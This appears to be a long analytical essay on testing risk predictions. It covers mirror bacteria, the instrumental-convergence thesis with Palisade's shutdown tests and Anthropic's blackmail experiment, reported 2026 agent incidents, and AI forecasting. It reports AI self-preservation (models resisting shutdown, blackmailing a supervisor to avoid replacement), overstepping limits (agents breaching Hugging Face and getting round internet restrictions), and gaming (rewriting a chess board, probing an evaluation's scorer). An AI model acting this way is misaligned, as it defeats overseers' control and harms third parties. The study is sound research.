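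The weakest step in the warning about mirror bacteria is the inference from a poor immune response to lethal infection in many species. Researchers can expose immune cells to mirror molecules. A strong response would count heavily against the warning, but a weak one would not confirm it, because tests on separate molecules cannot show whether a whole cell would outgrow the remaining defences. Only testing an actual mirror bacterium could show that directly, and if the warning is right, a single escape could be irreversible.

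The case for restraint therefore depends partly on what people would give up. As with imported plants, a small chance of harm justifies refusal only if the damage would be much greater than the lost benefit. Researchers expected recombinant bacteria to produce insulin and much else, so only a fairly high chance of harm would have justified a permanent ban. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can get most of the benefits of mirror bacteria by making the molecules in other ways. If they are right, the lost benefit is small and the damage could be enormous, so even a low probability that the untested links hold justifies not building the cell.

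## Whether capable AI systems resist shutdown and seek resources

Biologists could test single links in a feared chain of events when testing the whole chain was too dangerous. AI researchers have begun to do the same with one link in the argument about superintelligence, the claim that a capable system would try to keep running and gain resources, whatever its final aim. Theorists made this claim years before anyone had a system that could be used to test it, so researchers have a rare chance to compare a prediction about advanced AI with what later systems did.

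### The prediction

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He thought that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because each of these would help it win at chess. He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

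Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent to reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combined it with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. His argument about survival is short:

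1. An agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. If it is still running then, it can act to make that goal more likely.
3. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival.

The argument doesn't apply to a goal that the agent will complete before the shutdown. Bostrom also pointed out that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy and more reason to ensure that some system keeps pursuing its goal.

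If a capable system shuts down when asked, a defender of the thesis can reply that its developers counteracted the drive. Popper's rule then requires the defender to say which precautions would be enough to counteract it.

### A theorem about options

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, set by a reward function. An optimal agent always takes the route that earns the most reward.

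A toy case shows how the result works. An agent can shut down, which is one end state, or continue and then choose among three others. It stays in its end state forever, so only the value of that state matters. Suppose the four values are random draws from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest value, so continuing is best three times in four. If continuing led to n end states, it would be best in n/(n + 1) of cases.

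The theorem holds without the random draw. Take any four different values, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four states, and shutting down gets the 10 in 6 of these. In each of those 6, swapping the value of shutting down with that of A, B or C produces an assignment in which continuing is best. Continuing is best in 18 assignments and shutting down in 6. Turner and colleagues proved that such swaps are available whenever one set of outcomes contains a copy of another, so at least as many assignments favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore make it best not to die immediately.

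They also defined power, as how well an agent could do from a state s on average across reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. An agent about to choose among A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards, so an agent that avoids shutdown is seeking power in this sense.

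Turner and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their argument. Counting reward assignments treats them all as equally likely, whereas developers try to specify good ones. The proof covers only agents that act optimally in a finite world, though the team expected the main conclusions to generalise. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

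### From optimal agents to trained ones

Developers use rewards to adjust a network, and the resulting system may have aims other than maximising reward, or no stable aim at all. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) therefore limited his prediction to trained systems to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. That year he also argued, in the essay "Reward is not the optimization target", that trained systems do not generally optimise that reward.

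*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to agents that are not optimal. Roughly, the result holds if changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. In the toy case, an agent that always chose the second-best end state, or even the worst, would also continue three times in four. That figure comes from counting the end states on each side and treating them alike, so it does not depend on the agent's intelligence.

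The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes this way of counting in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the single off state with a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the toy case, nine such states would bring the total to twelve, and the agent would end up in one of the nine three times in four. If that result seems wrong because any sensible agent would value the nine idle states about equally, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

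Thorstad also objects that nobody's values are chosen at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a crossing and few ways to help her, but this doesn't make an ordinary person likely to rob her. He adds that language models already understand a good deal of morality. When he asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The reply shows that the model could identify the right answer, but not what it would do if it had the power to act. His objection undermines the theorem as a forecast, but it assumes that training will instil roughly the right values, which people who fear misalignment doubt.

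In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, also a philosopher, accepts the random draw for the sake of argument and still reaches a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's. Gallow proves that an agent with randomly drawn desires, making a one-off choice between two acts, is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. The agent in the toy case continues more often, three times in four, because it can choose among A, B and C later. If continuing led to one of them by chance, the agent would be comparing one random value with the average of three, and if the values were spread evenly it would continue only half the time.

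Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources as such. Leaving less to chance doesn't always require survival, since a very disruptive agent might do it by shutting down. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the bias towards keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

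Gallow also argues that an AI system wouldn't necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would require them to give up too much and would probably fail. He concludes that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone and call for "more careful empirical work".

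These criticisms narrow the theory to a conditional prediction. A system will tend to avoid shutdown if it has a goal that extends into the future, can tell that shutdown would interfere with that goal, and gives little weight to obeying its operators. The theory doesn't show whether any real system meets these conditions.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems, ran the best-known test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would run a script that turned it off. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's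 Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

These models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more, so we cannot tell from the figures alone whether they resisted to preserve themselves or to finish the task. The team therefore varied the instructions. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent of runs in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task. It still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when told to put shutdown above everything else.

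Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the operators would shut the model down to erase it and replace it with a more capable one. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the models were protecting their own existence, since the threat had become worse, but it fits Bostrom's thesis better, because a more capable successor might do the task better. Palisade, by contrast, had reported that models resisted more often after a warning that they would never run again. A model's response may therefore depend on whether the wording presents the shutdown as a loss or as a sensible upgrade.

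Thorstad accepts that the study shows some systems resisting shutdown in some situations. He denies that we can learn much from it about situations in which a system's actions would lead to a catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, the team studied a single task, and only one of the thirteen models still had a substantial problem when given clear instructions. His conclusion seems right. But the remaining 2 per cent is not trivial, because an emergency stop should not fail one time in fifty.

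### The blackmail experiment

The other widely cited test comes from "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They had a model handle email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The team tested sixteen models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96 per cent.

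The team could remove the threat of replacement, the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the firm's new plans, or both. In the control condition, which had neither, the models almost never resorted to blackmail, so finding a secret was not enough to explain it. With the threat alone, many models still resorted to blackmail. When the emails added that the replacement would share the model's goals, blackmail became less common but stayed far above the control level.

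The theory explains the drop, since shutdown threatens a system's goals less when its successor shares them. It explains the remaining blackmail less well, because a system that cared only about its assigned goal would have had little reason to object to the shutdown. A system continuing a familiar kind of story would behave in much the same way, since the scene contains a guilty secret and a deadline, and a reader of thrillers would expect someone to use the secret before the deadline passes.

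Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. It adds that the company knew of no such case in real use at the time. Inferring this strategic reasoning from the model's written reasoning is open to doubt, because what a model writes before acting may not reflect what caused the action.

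In a further variation, the team asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the supervisor in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, the difference has at least two possible explanations. Models may behave better when they suspect that someone is watching, in which case tests understate the danger. Or a model that was already playing along with the story may have been more likely both to call it real and to commit the blackmail.

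### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. All of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. By 1978, a researcher who worked with a gorilla was claiming that language was no longer unique to humans.

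Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded every session and counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. The data fitted at least as well with the more mundane hypothesis that the animals signed for things they liked until someone handed them over. Terrace's results ended most of the funding for such research.

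Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", their subject's usual name for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals:

- Some of the evidence is anecdotal. People often retell how GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep machines out, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser.
- Many studies lack a proper control or a rival hypothesis. In a study of chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which they accept as hacking, but the researchers' definition also covered moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad.
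- It is often unclear what would count as scheming. If a model has instructions to recommend one dessert and learns that another is better, it may waver between them. They argue that a model with orders both to finish a task and to shut down is in the same position, and only the cover story makes its wavering sound sinister.
- The language goes beyond the evidence. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed a wish to commit crimes, and a model can play many parts.

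Summerfield and colleagues apply the third point to the blackmail study, whose designers acknowledged closing off other ways for the model to meet its goal and putting it under strong pressure. The study therefore shows that models can behave like this, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues accept the theoretical reasons for expecting scheming, and ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

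The experiments themselves partly answer these objections. Anthropic's team compared the threatened model with an unthreatened one, and Palisade's published study varied the instructions across thirteen models. The dispute also differs from the one over ape research, where people disagreed about whether Washoe's signs were language at all. Nobody disputes that Grok 4 kept answering problems after the warning, and the argument is about why. To investigate that, researchers can run a model a thousand times with one sentence changed, which Terrace could not do with Nim.

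The comparison with an actor is also only partly reassuring, because a model, unlike an actor on stage, may have real tools. A model playing a blackmailer could email the threat to a real person, and whether the model was sincere would make no difference to the victim. The cause of the behaviour still matters for prediction, because it determines which situations would bring the behaviour out.

### Telling the explanations apart

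At least four explanations could account for a system resisting shutdown. It may avoid shutdown as a means to another goal, as Bostrom's thesis implies. It may be imitating human text, which often depicts machines resisting shutdown. It may have received unclear instructions and followed the wrong one. Or training may have left it with a habit of finishing tasks and getting past obstacles. Such habits can be crude. One simple agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none.

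These explanations imply different results if researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | Means to an end | Imitation | Unclear instructions | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The task is complete before the shutdown | Resistance stops | Little change | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |
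| A plain order puts shutdown first | Resistance falls if the system gives weight to orders | Resistance may fall | Resistance stops | Resistance falls partly |
| Shutdown would help to achieve the goal | The system shuts down willingly | Resistance continues | Little change | Resistance continues |
| The training text contains no rebellious machines | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |

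Unclear instructions seem to be the best explanation for Palisade's results with GPT-5 and o3, because a plain request removed nearly all the resistance. A learned habit fits Grok 4 better, since it usually kept resisting even after the team had spelled out what to do. Unclear instructions cannot explain the blackmail, which nobody had asked for. Blackmail fell only partly when the successor shared the model's goals, which suggests a mixture of imitation and reasoning about how to achieve those goals.

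None of these results distinguishes the theory from other explanations. Its distinctive prediction is that resistance should depend on how much shutdown would hinder the system's goal. A convincing test would assign many unrelated goals in bland language that doesn't resemble a thriller, and vary whether shutdown would hinder the goal, make no difference or help. If the same system resisted only when shutdown would hinder its goal, whatever that goal was, imitation and habit would be poor explanations. Equal resistance in all three cases would count against the theory.

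Bostrom also expected more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons better, so resistance should grow with ability unless developers counteract it. The three most capable models in Palisade's study resisted shutdown most. But developers had also trained them heavily to complete long tasks, and a trained habit of getting past obstacles would produce the same pattern. The two explanations may even merge as training becomes more varied, because a system that has learned to get past every kind of obstacle has learned something close to reasoning about means to an end.

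### The incidents of 2026

From July to September 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents had done things nobody had authorised. These cases are useful as field observations, partly because no researcher had written a scenario to provoke them, though they were not experiments on shutdown.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

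This supports a modest version of the theory. The agents sought access nobody had given them because it was useful for something else, which is what instrumental convergence means. Their behavior also resembles that of Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines to win. But the motive METR describes fits a learned habit just as well. Training rewards systems for scoring highly, so it may have directly produced the agents' interest in the scorer, without their working it out from a distant goal. Also, the thesis is that agents with very different goals will converge on the same means, but these agents apparently shared one goal.

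The theory would have stronger support if agents kept their access after they understood the scoring, gathered resources that had no use in the evaluation, or tried to stay running when OpenAI moved to contain them. METR's judgement of the agents' motives also warrants some caution, to the extent that it relies on what the agents wrote about their own reasoning.

The evidence is weaker than the number of agents makes it look, because the seven hundred agents were exchanging messages and so were not independent observations. Statistically, they may be closer to a single observation. As with introduced species, people also mostly hear about the cases that caused trouble, and nobody can calculate a base rate without knowing how many similar evaluations passed without incident.

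The other disclosures are harder to interpret. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A model in a misconfigured evaluation may be carrying out its assignment in the wrong place, which is dangerous but not resistance to control. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got round a restriction on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. That is a clearer case of a system getting past a barrier, but again the access was apparently a means to something else.

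The Next Web reported on 28 September that the UK AI Security Institute had run simulated tests on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase fits Bostrom's thesis if Astra is the more capable model. But OpenAI probably also trained the two models differently, so a fairer test would compare models of different ability trained on the same tasks and rewards.

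## Forecasts of AI progress and of AI catastrophe

The thesis of instrumental convergence has no date attached, so its defenders can always wait for a more capable system. Forecasters, by contrast, give a year or a probability, and anyone can check how they did once the year has passed. Such checks already work for many forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, but not for forecasts of catastrophe. The same people often make both kinds of forecast, which makes it easy to treat a good record on capabilities as evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe.

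### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 70 per cent is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so a fair score has to build up over many questions. The best-known method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

B = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

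Suppose eight of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 80 per cent scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. One who gave each of them 99 per cent scores (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²)/10 = 0.196, which is worse, because the extra confidence raises the score more on the two misses than it lowers it on the eight hits. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

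The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the probability at 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, put it at 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On this question, the experts therefore had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 0 is the best possible score and 1 the worst.

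One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen. But the institute's review in 2025 found that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it by more. In 2020, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was that the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024, the forecast was around 2031. Forecasters who expected slow progress have therefore done badly on questions about what AI can do, though some who expected very fast progress have also been wrong.

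### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts extrapolate the same measurement by METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert on the tasks it completes.

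METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs a model six times on each task and then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a model with a two-hour horizon reaches that level only on tasks of about half an hour.

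The smooth curve hides how much success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series and every 89 days since 2024. The older tasks had given 109 days for the period since 2024, so the choice of tasks alone can noticeably change the trend.

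The choice of trend matters even more. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Starting from 12 hours, the slower trend leads to tasks of about one working week after a year, and the faster trend to tasks of about five working weeks.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so the data only weakly constrain the upper limit of its ability, and Lee reports that METR's 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

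Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The jump from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within that easier range, while the later jump from 40 minutes to several hours was outside it and may represent more progress than the chart suggests.

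The most important doubts are about external validity. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measurement about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most work depends on context and on other people's judgement. Models also do worse when people judge their work as a whole. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because systems that fail at tidy hour-long tasks are unlikely to manage untidy month-long ones. The horizon is therefore at least evidence of what AI can't yet do.

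METR has also tried to measure real work. In a randomised trial, developers who used AI tools from early 2025 took 19 per cent longer, though they believed the tools had saved them time. A repeat with newer tools failed. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to be assigned to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had improved, but the earlier trial gives reason to doubt users' estimates of how much.

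In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast that AI will soon direct its own research depends on progress in judgement as well as coding, so a trend line from coding supports only part of the forecast.

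### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had written a similar piece in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the 2021 piece, written before ChatGPT existed, got the next four years roughly right, but it lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but readers can check the 2021 text.

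In the 2025 scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself. Progress then accelerates, passing human level in the middle of that year and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario also included predictions that could be checked sooner, such as coding agents scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The best public models scored about 75 per cent that August. The forecasters later graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. They had a conflict of interest in grading their own work, although the 65 per cent estimate was unflattering to them.

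By then they had also pushed back their dates. The magazine editor Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that their December 2025 model gave central dates of May 2031 for a system that could do nearly all coding by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. He attributes the delay largely to limits on electricity, data centres and chips, which the new model treated in more detail. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian site relaying The Guardian.

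In November 2026 he reversed direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". The main new evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

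Some informed people had not expected this result. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. However, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, calling it proprietary. In the report, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive, while overall progress had only roughly doubled. Part of the gap may come from waiting for experiments to run, and part from the sort of overestimate that developers made in METR's trial.

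Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that real research tasks are much messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems could do with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because Naam is looking at the length of task an AI can handle and Mowshowitz at how fast a company's models improve. A reader can therefore call the same scenario ahead of schedule or far behind, depending on the measure. Forecasters could prevent this by naming the measure beforehand, as *AI 2027* did for SWE-bench.

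### When forecasters may move their dates

Critics complain that a forecaster who keeps changing the date can never be wrong. Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions suggests that a change is acceptable if it exposes the forecast to a new test. If the forecast is a probability, the revision must also not erase the earlier forecast. If someone gave an event a 90 per cent chance of happening by 2025 and then, after it failed to happen, a 20 per cent chance by 2030, the first forecast still has a Brier score of 0.81.

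A forecaster can also push back a predicted date without being evasive. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a certain kind of system has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. The median arrival date, by which the system is as likely as not to have arrived, is then about six and a half years away. If six years pass without the system and the forecaster still believes the chance is 10 per cent a year, the median date will again be about six and a half years away. Those six years are still evidence against higher estimates. The probability of six years without the system is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, if the annual chance is 10 per cent, but less than 5 per cent if the annual chance is 40 per cent. A forecaster who started at 40 per cent and keeps that estimate after six such years is ignoring evidence.

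A median date alone is nearly impossible to prove wrong, because it gives the event a 50 per cent chance of happening by then, and its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A forecast is easier to prove wrong if it also includes the dates by which the forecaster gives the event a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance.

Revisions can also show that the earlier forecast was careless. If a forecaster can already tell that next month's estimate will be higher, this month's is too low. Mowshowitz makes this criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He argues that many of the forecasters who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. Kokotajlo revised his dates in both directions after evidence he could point to, and his old dates remain on record, so it seems unfair to accuse him of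 escaping refutation. It is harder to know how much one redacted report should change anyone's forecast.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set a good example by revising her forecasts openly. In January she published forecasts for 2026, and only weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged those about software engineering much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a reason for its forecast as well as a date. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up a large share of spending on computing. If that share grows large and progress does not slow, both the forecast and the theory behind it will have failed.

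### Probabilities of extinction

None of this carries over easily to forecasts of catastrophe. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most thorough case against using such forecasts, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that each fails for AI extinction:

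1. **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.
2. **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to damage. No comparable theory covers technology and the way governments respond to it.
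3. **Judgement.** A forecaster can simply offer a number and point to a good record. But judgement must still draw on past cases or theory, and a record on elections or exchange rates doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a forecaster's track record whether they exaggerate the probability of rare events. In their example, one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

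The trillion comes from giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck swamps the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below the rival's floor, e. The average gap per question is then e³/3, with a variance of about e⁴/3, so the number of questions needed is roughly

1.645² × (e⁴/3) / (e³/3)² ≈ 8/e²

or about 80,000 when e is 0.01. Only about 800 of those questions concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, so a test made up of such events could be far shorter. Exaggeration of rare events is therefore detectable in principle. But nobody has 800 settled questions that resemble human extinction, so the conclusion about AI survives on the strength of the missing reference class.

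Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that scoring rules also reward forecasters for choosing the upper end of a range. Someone who finds 1 per cent and one in a million equally plausible should report the average, about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. But the average is the right number for weighing expected losses, so it isn't a distortion when used for that purpose.

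Estimates of the risk vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. The institute's later review found little relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their concern about extinction, so short-term accuracy does not yet provide a basis for choosing between their estimates.

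The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts carried out in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, suggests that such numbers are unreliable. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Other respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. The second possibility cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. About 85 per cent of the people invited did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

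The newest warnings give closer dates. Mother Jones reports that in November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. The short deadline makes the forecast checkable, but nobody can score it without a numerical probability. Even with one, six months without a disaster would be weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Someone who had given 10 per cent would get a Brier score of 0.01 and someone who had given 1 per cent would get 0.0001, but that outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under the 1 per cent forecast as under the 10 per cent forecast.

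### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

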